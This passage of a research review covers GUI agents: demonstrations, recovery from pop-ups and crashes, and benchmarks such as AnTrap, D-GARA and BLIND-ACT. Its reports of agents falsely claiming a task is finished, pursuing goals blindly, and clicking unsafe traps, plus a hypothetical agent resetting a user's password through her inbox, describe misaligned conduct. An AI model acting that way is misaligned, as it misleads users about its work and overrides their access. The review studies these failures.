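For the 33 office tasks, the team made the demonstrations from a stronger agent's successful runs on the same tasks that UI-Mate would face. Annotators filled in unfinished parts and cut redundant ones, including loops in which the agent recovered from an error. They also kept answers such as data values out of the demonstrations.

These demonstrations still revealed a lot, such as how many times to repeat a sequence and which branch to take. The starting conditions contained almost no edge cases in the sense used here, because the stronger agent had already dealt with whatever was unusual about the task. In one case from the report, adapted from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, the agent must complete a visa-related form that requires proof of $18,000 in funding, but one of the available certificates is for only $12,000. With a demonstration, UI-Mate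 found the right certificate and scored 99.5%. Without one, it misread the documents, submitted the $12,000 certificate and scored 24.5%. The demonstration had shown which documents to inspect and how to cross-check the values. Someone who recorded an ordinary application, with a single certificate for the right amount, might have skipped that check.

The screens that UI-Mate reached by straying from the demonstrated path remained unfamiliar. The annotators had removed the footage that might have shown how to get back. This made the demonstrations cleaner, but the results therefore measure the value of demonstrations edited to show only the successful path.

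The team picked 30 OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate had failed and a stronger agent could solve. When UI-Mate tried them again without a demonstration, it averaged 40.3% and solved six of them in all five attempts, so some of the original failures must have been bad luck. The new attempts provide a baseline that accounts for this luck, so the 25.5-point gain from demonstrations is probably real for these tasks. The gain may be much smaller on tasks in general, because UI-Mate already scores 77% on OSWorld as a whole without demonstrations, which leaves much less room for improvement.

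UI-Mate solved six of the 30 tasks in every new attempt, so a demonstration could only lower its average on those, which fell from 100% to 80%. On the other 24, the average rose from about 25% to 62%. Six tasks are far too few to estimate the risk of adding a demonstration to work that an agent already does well, and one task accounts for most of the loss.

### When the demonstration made things worse

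That task, which involves several applications, went from five successes in five attempts without a demonstration to none in five with one. Chance would rarely produce so large a drop. On a task in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, UI-Mate succeeded twice in five attempts without the demonstration and never with it. This smaller drop could be luck, particularly with 30 tasks to compare. With the demonstration, UI-Mate's runs on the Writer task also shrank from an average of 85 steps to 31, closer to the demonstration's 16.

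Demonstrations also lowered scores on some of the office tasks. Without a demonstration, the agent got full marks in every run on only one of the 33 tasks, and its average on that task fell to 82% with a demonstration. On another task, the progress score dropped from 53% to 18%, even though the runs became longer. Each demonstration showed the same task the agent was doing, so a mismatch between tasks can't explain the failures. The *UI-Mate* report suggests that the agent misapplied the demonstrated procedure or that the procedure conflicted with the current state of the interface. That is plausible, since one wrong click can put the agent on a screen that the next listed step doesn't fit.

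Demonstrations can also draw an agent away from a better method. Kimi K2.6 often used typed commands on the GameDev tasks to bypass long sequences of clicks, while the demonstrations mainly used the graphical interface. On a task to set up the note-taking program Obsidian, Kimi's average run grew from 193 steps to 463 with the demonstration, while its score rose only from 86.7% to 87.3%. On a mapping task, the demonstration also led to a longer run, but the score rose from 70% to 100%. The agent has to tell whether the clicks in a recording are essential to the task or just how that person happened to do it.

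The demonstration affects how long UI-Mate works before it stops, even though the agent doesn't replay it. Across the 30 OSWorld tasks, the rank correlation between the number of steps in the demonstration and in the agent's runs rose from 0.66 without the demonstration to 0.86 with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that both numbers put the tasks in the same order.

### Checking after every action

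UI-Mate relies on the model to signal when a subtask is complete. *Syll* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that checks its place in the demonstration after every action. Syll stores an expected result with each demonstrated step. The model receives the previous, current and next steps, chooses an action, and compares the new screenshot with the results expected for the current and next steps. If either one matches, an ADVANCE signal moves the agent forward in the demonstration. A loading screen produces a WAIT signal. If the screen matches neither expected result, Syll keeps its place and issues a repair signal. When the agent can't find the target of its next action, it uses a RECOVER signal to look again without moving ahead.

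WAIT prevents repeated clicks while a program is starting. In a single screenshot, that program may look just like one that never received the click, so an agent without a record of its place in the task may click again. In a test, the agent had to open the farming game Stardew Valley, go to the Load menu and select a particular saved farm. With the demonstration, it completed all three phases with three actions and eight checks of the screen. With only the instruction, it opened the game and found the Load button but never selected the save. It used all 15 steps it was allowed and returned ten times to phases it had already completed.

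The comparison used one run per condition, on the demonstrated task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the screen resolution, visual theme or language. The guided run never left the demonstrated path, so it provides a little evidence about waiting and almost none about repair. Syll's checks would also miss the error that the clerk's skill misses, and would still produce ADVANCE if a euro invoice were submitted in dollars.

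### Demonstrations of a different task

The clerk needs the agent to enter new invoices, whose values, layout or applicable rules may differ from those of the invoice in her recording.

To test this, the UI-Mate team paired 45 OSWorkerBench tasks with human recordings of related tasks that differ in names, values, starting states and details of execution. *UI-Mate* describes only a pilot on ten of these pairs and gives no systematic results. In the pilot, demonstrations helped on balance once the team had repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task, but performance was still too unstable for the team to present it as a main result.

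That adjustment matters because the pointer goes through the workflow's subtasks only once. A workflow drawn from a recording of two customers has subtasks for two customers. If the new task has five, someone has to add three copies of the segment, or the agent has to recognize that the steps should repeat. Someone who adds the right number of copies also gives the agent the number of customers, which on some tasks is part of what it would have to find out.

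Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested tasks that differed from the demonstrations on a larger scale in *ShowUI-Aloha*. For each recorded action, their system writes a short description of the screen, the user's apparent intention, the action, and the expected change. A planning model uses these descriptions as a loose reference, together with the current screenshot. After each action, the system checks the result and replans if the screen isn't as expected.

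The researchers recreated 361 OSWorld tasks on Windows and Mac computers. For each task, a person demonstrated a modified version, and the agent then attempted the original once. One original task was to copy all files with a certain name pattern while preserving their folder structure. Its demonstration showed someone copying a single file called "pikachu" from one folder to another. Repeating the demonstration would fail the original task, so the agent had to combine the demonstrated method with the original task's instruction.

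The agent completed 217 of the 361 tasks, or 60.1%, and the researchers gave no partial credit. The overall figure doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped. For that, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 19 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 15 |
| Without the demonstration | 11 |

Eight extra successes out of 30 is encouraging, but the sample is small and each task got a single attempt. The planning model was GPT-4o, which is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model would probably do better without a demonstration.

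Zhang and colleagues also say that their agent remains effective when layouts shift or unexpected dialogs appear. The agent has a way to respond, since it plans from the current screenshot and checks each result. But the experiment changed the tasks and didn't deliberately introduce new layouts or dialogs, so it can't show how often the response works. The agent's most common error was selecting the wrong element, especially among similar icons in crowded toolbars. It also struggled to select an exact stretch of text by dragging, and a better account of the user's intention wouldn't fix either problem.

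The modified demonstrations kept the logic of the original task and changed details such as file names and paths. For the clerk, this is more like processing the next dollar invoice than the euro one. ShowUI-Aloha's results therefore support the idea that an agent can reuse a method with new inputs, but they offer much less evidence about whether it can handle an input that calls for a different method.

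### One demonstration for a whole pile of receipts

Repetitive work is another test, because the agent sees how to handle a few items and must then handle the rest. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 such tasks, among them entering a stack of receipts into an expense report and recording marks for a set of exam papers. A typical task takes a person between 50 and 200 steps. The documents vary realistically in layout, and some are scans while others are photographs taken at an angle.

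A recording of such work is too long to give to the model whole. In the GraphDemo study, a demonstration that covers a single item runs to about 30 steps and 9 million tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images. GraphDemo turns the demonstration into a graph. Each node holds a short description of one step and its screenshots, and the links between nodes record the actions. The descriptions stay in the model's input throughout. At each step, the system finds the node that best matches the agent's planned action and adds the screenshots for that node and its neighbors to the input.

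GraphDemo has no pointer that counts through the items, so it can use the same nodes for the fifth receipt as for the second. But the agent's plan determines which part of the demonstration it sees in detail, so an agent that plans to upload a receipt before reading it may well retrieve the step about uploading.

The researchers tried GraphDemo with Agent S2.5, an agent framework, running on GPT-5. They also tried an orchestrator, a program that splits the task into single items and gives each one to a fresh copy of the agent. They measured the share of individual fields that were correct and the share of items that were correct in full:

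| Setup | Fields correct | Items fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| With orchestrator | 29.1% | 16.0% |
| With GraphDemo | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| With both | 40.8% | 27.4% |

The demonstration helped in all five kinds of work in the benchmark. For business tasks, the share of fully correct items rose from 40% to 60%. For education tasks, which require comparing information from several sources, it rose from zero to only 16%. Wu and colleagues say the method brings a weaker agent close to the best one they tested, GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use. This is true for business tasks, but overall GPT-5.4 got 51% of items fully right without a demonstration, ten points more than the guided agent, and people got 81%.

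The orchestrator's poor results show how an error by one copy of the agent can mislead the next. In one expense report, the first four receipts went in correctly. On the fifth, the agent decided that the receipts already uploaded were wrong and removed them. It then looked in the wrong folder for the file it needed, couldn't find it and reported failure. The next copy began with a form that had all its numbers filled in but its receipts missing. It had no record of the error, so it assumed its job was to upload a receipt, uploaded one and reported its item as complete.

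Adding GraphDemo improved the orchestrator's results but left them well below those of GraphDemo alone. The person who made the demonstration hadn't deleted any receipts, so the graph had no step for restoring them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't force the agent to keep to the demonstration, and that the demonstration can't help the agent recover once it has strayed.

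## What do agents do when something unexpected interrupts a task?

Researchers test how well agents cope with anomalies such as the clerk's expired login by deliberately interrupting tasks that the agents can often complete. Success rates usually fall, but how far depends on the agent, the kind of interruption and how the researchers calculate the rates.

### How far success falls

In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 236 tasks. Their test suite, AnTrap, runs on simulated Android phones where each action changes what the agent sees next, so an agent that taps the wrong thing has to find its own way back.

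Each model attempted the tasks undisturbed and again with ten kinds of incident, one incident per run, at a random moment. The pop-ups include permission requests, notifications and full-screen advertisements. In other runs, the test software blurs part of the screenshot, ignores every command for several steps as if the phone had frozen, or presses the Home button. Some incidents imitate the agent's own errors, for instance by shifting a tap 20 to 50 pixels before it reaches the phone. Gan and colleagues designed the incidents so that every task could still be completed, and people's success rate hardly changed. These are the percentages of tasks completed by people and by four of the models:

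| | No incident | Pop-up | Frozen screen | Jump to home screen or app list | Average over all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 26.3 | 47.7 |

Across all 16 models, pop-ups lowered scores by about 11 points on average, jumps out of the app by about 12, and hiding part of the screen by only about 4. GUI-Owl-7B, a small open-weight model, completed fewer than half as many tasks after a jump to the home screen, even though an agent can usually reopen the app and continue without losing any work.

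Differences of a point or two mean little, because in nine of the 158 combinations of model and incident, the model did slightly better with the incident than without it. A task also counts as completed if the agent succeeds in any of three attempts. The clerk's agent gets one attempt at each invoice, so rates measured this way would overstate how often it succeeds, with or without interruptions.

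Models that reason at length before acting did better on undisturbed tasks, but interruptions lowered their scores about as much as those of other models. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons first fell from 62.7% to 56.6%, and the version without this reasoning fell from 52.1% to 46.3%.

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, reported a similar test on websites as well as phones. They saved copies of real websites, added disturbances to the pages' code and ran the copies on their own machines, so the agents worked on interactive pages but not on the live internet. The benchmark has 207 tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance, including cookie banners, slow loading, misleading buttons and incoming calls. They tested seven agents, five on websites and two on phones. Six ran on GPT-5.5, so the differences among them come mostly from the software around the model. The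 seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

Every agent did worse with the disturbances. The best, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Wu and colleagues report these as relative losses of 16.6% and 42.9%, but the drops in percentage points were similar, at 14.2 and 13.4. The phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 14 of 35 tasks without disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three.

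Agents also had three attempts at each task here, but each attempt was limited to ten steps. An agent that uses four steps to get rid of an advertisement may run out before it finishes the task, and it then counts as a failure, just like an agent that never recovered. Gan and colleagues raised their own step limit by 15% to leave room for recovery.

Disturbances that affect timing, such as slow pages and incoming calls, reduced success by 35% in relative terms, compared with 16% for changes in appearance. An agent can often find a button in an odd font, but it is harder to tell from a still screenshot whether a page is loading slowly or has failed.

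### From stored screenshots to live phones

Earlier tests couldn't show what happens after an agent mishandles an interruption. One of them, *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, June 2025), contains 5,318 tasks collected by recording people's ordinary use of 392 websites and Windows programs. In 200 of the tasks, something goes wrong: a click has no effect, a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) appears, an advertisement or cookie notice gets in the way, a page keeps loading, or the network connection drops. The agent sees a stored screenshot for each step and has to give the right action, which may be to wait or to call for human help. Yang and colleagues report that all five systems they tested, three general models and two specialized agents, did significantly worse on the abnormal tasks.

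Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, point out a weakness of this method, which is that the agent gets the correct next screenshot even after a wrong answer. On the clerk's login page, it could press the wrong button and still be shown the invoice form. Their own test, which first appeared in November 2025, uses 152 tasks in live Android apps such as Amazon, Facebook and Google Maps. The interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, crashes and update notices, and the agent's response affects what happens next. For example, if a navigation app requests location access, the phone opens its settings if the agent accepts and the app closes if it refuses.

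The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Model | Solved without interruption | Solved with interruption | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 56 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 36 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 37 |

Chen and colleagues measure robustness as the share of a model's original successes that it repeats when interrupted. GPT-4o repeated 70 of 105, or 67%, but it also solved 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one. Interruptions are unlikely to make tasks easier, so much of the change in both directions is probably ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o's net loss was 13 tasks, and a split as uneven as 35 lost to 22 gained would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Chance can't explain the result for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which lost 55 tasks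 and gained five.

All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Their mistakes are more useful, because some of them also appear in the newer tests.

### Getting past the interruption

The simplest good response is to close the interruption and carry on with the task. Agents are fairly good at this when there is a button to close it. An update notice in D-GARA might offer "Install Now" and "Close", and agents typically chose "Close".

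Chen and colleagues then removed the easy option, so an agent had to, for example, install the update and navigate back to the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated 96% of its earlier successes when both buttons were available, but 41% when only the harder one was. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the figure dropped from 82% to 9%. A test made up mostly of pop-ups with a close button could therefore make an agent look much more robust than it is.

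The clerk's expired login is more like the version without a close button, because closing the page would leave the agent with no way into the accounting program. Even after someone has signed in again, the form may have lost what the agent typed, and the agent may have to reopen the PDF and restart the invoice. An agent that is good at closing advertisements may never have had to recover from an interruption like this.

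### Trying again and wandering off

Agents can also keep trying an action that has already failed. In one RealGUINoise disturbance, a page fails to load and offers a retry button that always leads back to the same error. Pressing the button once is sensible, since many loading errors are temporary, but by the third identical error page the agent should be looking for another way to get the information. Similarly, when the phone freezes in AnTrap, the screenshots stay the same until it recovers, whatever the agent does. Unlike pressing the retry button, though, waiting can work.

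Gan and colleagues told at least one of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, not to immediately repeat an action that had no effect, but to work out what went wrong and, for example, close a pop-up. Claude's score still fell by 9 points with pop-ups and 11 with frozen screens. Without a run that left out the warning, it is impossible to say how much it helped.

An interruption can also lead the agent away from its task. In one RealGUINoise run, an agent had to look up a calorie count on Google. A fake search box appeared over the page, and the agent typed its query there. When pressing Enter did nothing, it clicked the box's search icon and landed on a page with the message "You are hijacked!" It went back, then stopped and reported that it had found no result. In the undisturbed run, the agent read the answer from Google's results.

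Another agent, shopping for a white dress, clicked a misleading banner and ended up on the same kind of page. It searched the page's source code for "white dress", then for "dress", and eventually returned to the shop. By the time it had typed "white dress" into the shop's search box, it had run out of steps.

Wu and colleagues use the hijacked page, which is itself harmless, to represent the damage a wrong click could do on a real site. They count a run as unsafe if the agent reaches that page or takes any action on a list of unsafe actions for the task. When disturbances were added, the share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because some of the disturbances are traps that lead to the hijacked page, and the clean pages don't contain them.

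An agent that can't sign in to the clerk's accounting program might click "Forgot password?" on the login page. It probably has access to her inbox, since the invoice arrived by email, so it could open the reset message and choose a new password. Each step would bring it closer to submitting the invoice, but the clerk would then be locked out of the program without knowing why.

### Stopping early, or carrying on as if nothing had happened

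The clerk loses a minute or two if the agent stops at the login page and tells her that the invoice is unfinished. If the agent reports success instead, which is a false completion, she may not find out until the supplier asks for payment.

Gan and colleagues describe a false completion by GUI-Owl-7B, which had to delete several entries from an expenses app. The agent completed the task without interference, but when the test software pushed it out of the app at the fifth step, it treated the task as finished. In another run, the software shifted one of the agent's taps. The agent continued as though the tap had hit its target, and failed the task.

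Chen and colleagues warn that agents don't reliably report when they have finished, even without an interruption. Larger models may report it too early, while smaller ones may not report it at all. The researchers' test therefore checks the app's state after every action instead of relying on the agent's report.

An agent that stops early can also look steadier than it is. Wu and colleagues compared each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task by counting the steps they would need to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. AppAgent's disturbed runs differed least from its clean ones, although it completed the fewest tasks. A run that ends early has few extra steps to count. Self-Operating Computer's runs differed most, and it completed the most tasks, perhaps because it kept trying other routes.

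Sometimes an agent handles an interruption correctly but then fails because of what the interruption changed. In one D-GARA run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, where the box now contained a suggested term instead of its own. GPT-4o then pressed the search button without retyping its term. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's record of past actions, which still included the typing.

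The history $h_t$ did not match the current screenshot $o_t$, and the agent acted on the history. The clerk's agent could make the same mistake after she signs back in. The accounting program might show an empty invoice form while the agent's history shows every field as filled in. If the agent then presses Submit, the program would at best show an error message. If the program accepts incomplete records, it would create a bill with no amount.

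Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, study a broader tendency, which they call blind goal-directedness. An agent shows it when it pursues the user's goal regardless of whether the goal is feasible, safe, reliable or sensible in context. They describe three patterns, which might look like this in the clerk's office (the examples are invented):

- Lack of contextual reasoning: the agent enters an invoice although the supplier's email says that the attached version is wrong and a corrected one will follow.
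- Assumptions under ambiguity: the agent chooses an exchange rate for a euro invoice without knowing the company's rule.
- Contradictory or infeasible goals: the skill says to attach a PDF, the email doesn't contain one, and the agent attaches some other file.

The BLIND-ACT benchmark consists of 90 desktop tasks designed to bring out these patterns. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the average rate of blind goal-directedness was 80.8%. A language model did the judging, and its verdicts matched those of human judges about 94% of the time. Because the tasks invite this behavior, the rate doesn't measure how often the clerk's agent would behave this way on an ordinary morning.

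Extra instructions in the prompt lowered the rate, but the risk remained substantial. One reason may be that the agents sometimes acted against their own written reasoning, which would limit the benefit of prompting them to think about the context.

BLIND-ACT doesn't interrupt the agents, so it doesn't measure how they handle anomalies. Its results suggest why an interrupted agent might continue when stopping would be better, as in the password example. The models it tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The safety results in RealGUINoise measure something different, but they show that agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still sometimes made unsafe clicks during ordinary tasks.

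### What a demonstration might change

None of these studies describes giving an agent a demonstration of its task. Yang et al. and Chen et al. recorded people at work, but used the recordings to build their tests. The agents in AnTrap worked from an instruction, screenshots and their own history. The agents in RealGUINoise started each run with no memory of earlier runs.

We therefore can't assume that an agent with the clerk's skill would show drops of the same size. It would probably make the same kinds of mistakes, though, because it uses the same sort of model in the same sort of loop, and a clean recording adds no information about crashes or expired logins.

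A skill could still prevent some of these mistakes. It lists the steps of the task, so an agent that ends up on the home screen can look up where it was going. A final check for a confirmation with a reference number should also stop the agent from declaring the invoice finished at the login page. In the UI-Mate tests, demonstrations seemed to help mainly by keeping agents from stopping too early, but those tests didn't include interruptions.

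On the other hand, the skill could make an agent more likely to carry on regardless. The step after "enter the invoice number, date and amount" is to attach the PDF, even if the form has just lost its contents. In that case, the agent's history and the skill would both suggest that the form is filled in, while the screenshot would show it empty. UI-Mate's developers trained their model to prioritize the screenshot in such conflicts, but a general model that reads the clerk's skill may not have had that training.

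Gan and colleagues provide some loosely related evidence on what a model learns from undisturbed practice. They trained GUI-Owl-7B further by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it for completing them. The results were as follows, in percentages of test tasks completed:

| Type of test task | Before training | After undisturbed practice | After practice with the same incident |
|---|---|---|---|
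| With a pop-up | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| With a frozen screen | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| With a jump out of the app | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 |

Training on uninterrupted tasks raised agents' success on those tasks from 63.1% to 69.9%, but it did little for interrupted ones. Training with pop-ups helped agents handle them, but even training specifically on frozen screens or jumps out of the app barely helped with those interruptions. When the researchers spread the same amount of training across all ten kinds of interruption, success with pop-ups reached only 46.2%.

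This training changed the model's weights and used the model's own attempts. Neither happens when the clerk saves a skill, so the results are at most a hint that recording more trouble-free invoices wouldn't prepare her agent for an expired login.

A direct test would run each task under four conditions, with and without a skill and with and without an interruption. Suppose a skill raised success from 60% to 80% on undisturbed runs and from 50% to 55% on interrupted ones. The skill would help in both cases, but an interruption would lower success by 25 points with the skill, compared with 10 without it. A clerk who had tried the skill only on undisturbed runs would expect 80% success but get 55% on interrupted ones.

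## How does an agent notice a failed step and replan?

Suppose the clerk's agent selects the invoice PDF, but the upload fails and the form's attachment box stays empty. The agent first has to compare the new screenshot with the result it expected and notice that no file name has appeared. Then it has to work out which step went wrong, since the error could have happened much earlier than the last step, where it happened here. Next it either undoes the effects of the error or continues from the current screen, and it tries another method, such as dragging the file onto the form. If that fails too, it should keep trying only up to a limit, then stop and tell the clerk that the invoice isn't finished.

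### A check after each demonstrated step

*Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Microsoft system that builds most of this sequence into the software around the model. It starts from one recording of an expert doing the task. A model turns each recorded action into a written instruction that includes the expected effect. For example, the instruction to click the Start icon also includes the expectation that the Start menu will open.

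The agent carries out the instructions one at a time. After a click, a verifier (a separate request to the model GPT-4o) compares the screenshots from before and after and decides whether the step worked. If the step failed, a backtracker looks at the screenshot saved before it and plans a way back to that state, for example by closing a pop-up or pressing the browser's back button. The agent then tries the step again. The backtracker keeps a record of its failed attempts so it can try something different, and after a few failures, the system ends the run or asks a person for help.

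Li and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld tasks that other agents had found hard. Three of the six top-ranked agents had all failed the same 130 of the benchmark's 369 tasks, and the researchers drew 20 of these at random. A person demonstrated each task, and the agent then attempted it:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 12 (60%) |
| Without the backtracker | 9 (45%) |
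| Without the verifier or the backtracker | 8 (40%) |

The other agents scored zero because the researchers had picked tasks those agents failed. The demonstration probably accounts for most of the gain, since the agent completed eight tasks with no recovery mechanism. Only five of the 20 tasks needed a retry, and the agent had to restore an earlier screen first in only two. With a sample this small, a difference of four tasks could be luck. The result is also early, the model is now old, and the agent did exactly the tasks it had seen demonstrated.

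In the run that Li and colleagues publish in full, the verifier also skips typed text. In the clerk's case, it would not check the invoice number, date or amount.

### Comparing the screen with what should have happened

A check works better if the agent states beforehand what it expects to happen. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) uses a prompt that requires its phone agent to describe, with each action, how the screen should change. At the next step, the agent must state whether the action succeeded. If nothing changed, it must explain why the action failed before choosing a new one.

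A failed step is easy to notice when the screen doesn't change, but picking Harlow Packaging changes the screen too. The prediction, like a completion criterion in UI-Mate, must therefore specify which supplier should appear.

It also helps if the agent can judge a step as more than just a success or failure. The verifier in *EchoPath* (2026), an agent that replays earlier runs, classifies each step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. A step counts as succeeded only if the expected result is directly visible or other evidence proves it. If a Save window has opened but no file exists yet, the step has only progressed. When a step requires exact text, the verifier must also check for extra or missing characters, because a box containing "11,200" could otherwise pass a check for "1,200".

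The result can be wrong even if every step passes its check. According to *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents that worked through the screen sometimes completed a plausible sequence of steps and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved settings. An agent that enters invoices from PDFs would need to reopen each finished record and compare it with the PDF.

### Finding the step that went wrong

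The first visible sign of a mistake may appear well after the agent makes it. If the agent enters a bill under the wrong company named Harlow, it might notice only that the payment terms are 60 days instead of 30. Correcting the terms would still leave the bill with the wrong company.

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models trace failures to their source. They collected 204 failed OSWorld runs, and human annotators marked the earliest step that caused each failure. Two people working separately chose exactly the same step 86% of the time. In just over half of the runs, the cause was a planning or control error, such as skipping part of the task or misjudging progress, rather than misreading the screen or missing a button.

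The researchers then gave models a tool for inspecting individual steps, with screenshots from before and after each one. On the 144 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models found the exact step in 25% to 29% of runs and came within two steps of it in 45% to 48%. The models also had the information that the run had failed, which a working agent often lacks.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues let Claude continue from the point where its 50 steps had run out, with different kinds of help:

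| Help given to the agent | Tasks completed out of 144 |
|---|---|
| None beyond its own history | 18 (12.5%) |
| Its own diagnosis | 20 (13.9%) |
| A diagnosis by Gemini 2.5 Pro, plus notes on earlier failures | 37 (25.7%) |
| A diagnosis by a person | 42 (29.2%) |

The agent completed only two more tasks when it diagnosed its own errors. This may be because the misunderstanding that caused the error also affected the diagnosis. If so, asking the same model to think again would often help little. But even when a person explained what had gone wrong, the agent failed about 70% of the time. With the best automatic diagnosis, it corrected the original error in 60 runs but completed only 37 tasks.

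### Going back, or carrying on from here

Once the agent knows what went wrong, it can try to restore an earlier screen or repair the current one. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) first tested how much perfect restoration would help. After EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight agent, failed a task, they returned the computer to an earlier point in the run and let the agent try again up to five times. Resuming partway through, for instance one step before the error, worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only a few attempts.

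Agents seldom backtrack on their own. In a second test, Bang and colleagues took successful runs, led the agent off course, and checked whether it returned to where it had been. They required the restored screen to match the earlier one, and they replayed the remaining actions of the original run to see whether the task still succeeded. The replay catches changes that a screenshot can't show, such as an altered settings file.

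EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time when it simply continued with its task. The test gives no credit for fixing a mistake by moving forward, so EvoCUA may repair more of its errors than this figure suggests. Telling the agents to go back and showing them a picture of the target screen raised their success by an average of about 18 percentage points. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained most.

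The researchers also added explicit recovery to complete OSWorld runs:

| Model | Success without recovery step | Success with recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

These are averages of only two runs, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the two models that were poor at restoring a screen did slightly worse when they tried, which fits the earlier test. One agent meant to return to a list of fonts but scrolled down to look for Times New Roman while a terminal window still covered the list.

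If the clerk's agent has picked the wrong supplier but not yet clicked Submit, it can just pick the right one from the list, and going back would gain nothing. After Submit, pressing the back button may restore the form on the screen, but the bill remains in the accounts. Undoing that would mean cancelling the record, which the company may want a person to do.

### Taking over after a mistake

*Lost in Recovery* measures an agent's return to an earlier state, while GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark from Alibaba, measures whether an agent can finish the task by any route after an error. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure and sorted these mistakes into 11 types. They also corrected any unrelated mistakes earlier in the run.

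Each of the 1,216 test cases replays part of a failed run on a real desktop system, then lets the tested agent take over with the replayed steps in its history. The agent takes over 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the mistake. If the mistake was choosing Harlow Packaging, an agent taking over three steps later might find the number, date and amount already entered.

A language model reads the agent's first written thought after the takeover and judges whether it recognizes the error. Its verdicts matched people's at least 96% of the time. A selection of the results, in percentages:

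| Agent | Recognizes the error | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |

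RoTS-32B is the researchers' own model. The paper defines depth 0 inconsistently, once as a takeover right after the mistake and once as a takeover after correct steps only. That doesn't affect the results from depth 1 to depth 5, where every agent in the table lost between a fifth and a third of its success. Later steps can build on the mistake, and they fill the agent's history with actions that look like progress.

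Noticing an error is only part of recovering from it. GPT-5.1 recognized about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place to click, but it succeeded more than twice as often with Jedi. Much of that difference is probably general skill at using a computer, which any agent needs to complete the rest of the task. At depth 1, GPT-5.1 with Jedi succeeded in 44% of cases, more often than it recognized the error in its first thought, so it must sometimes have noticed the error later or corrected it without mentioning it.

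Some mistakes are much harder to recover from than others. Average success was 43% both after a click on the wrong button and after an action with no effect, 23% after a wrong value or option (the category that fits the wrong Harlow), and 13% after work on the wrong file, cells or slide. Each of these four categories contains only 36 to 68 examples, but the ordering makes sense because a missed click usually leaves an obvious sign, while a wrong choice often doesn't.

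### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Bu and colleagues also wanted to teach models to recover. Their method, called RoTS, had three agents attempt 20,000 tasks, starting with four runs per task, and then extended those runs for 32 rounds in two ways:

- In a successful run, the system returns to a step where the agent often proposes a wrong action and lets it continue from there. This tends to bring out new mistakes.
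- In a failed run, a model locates the error with the help of other attempts at the same task and writes some advice. An agent then continues from the bad screen with that advice.

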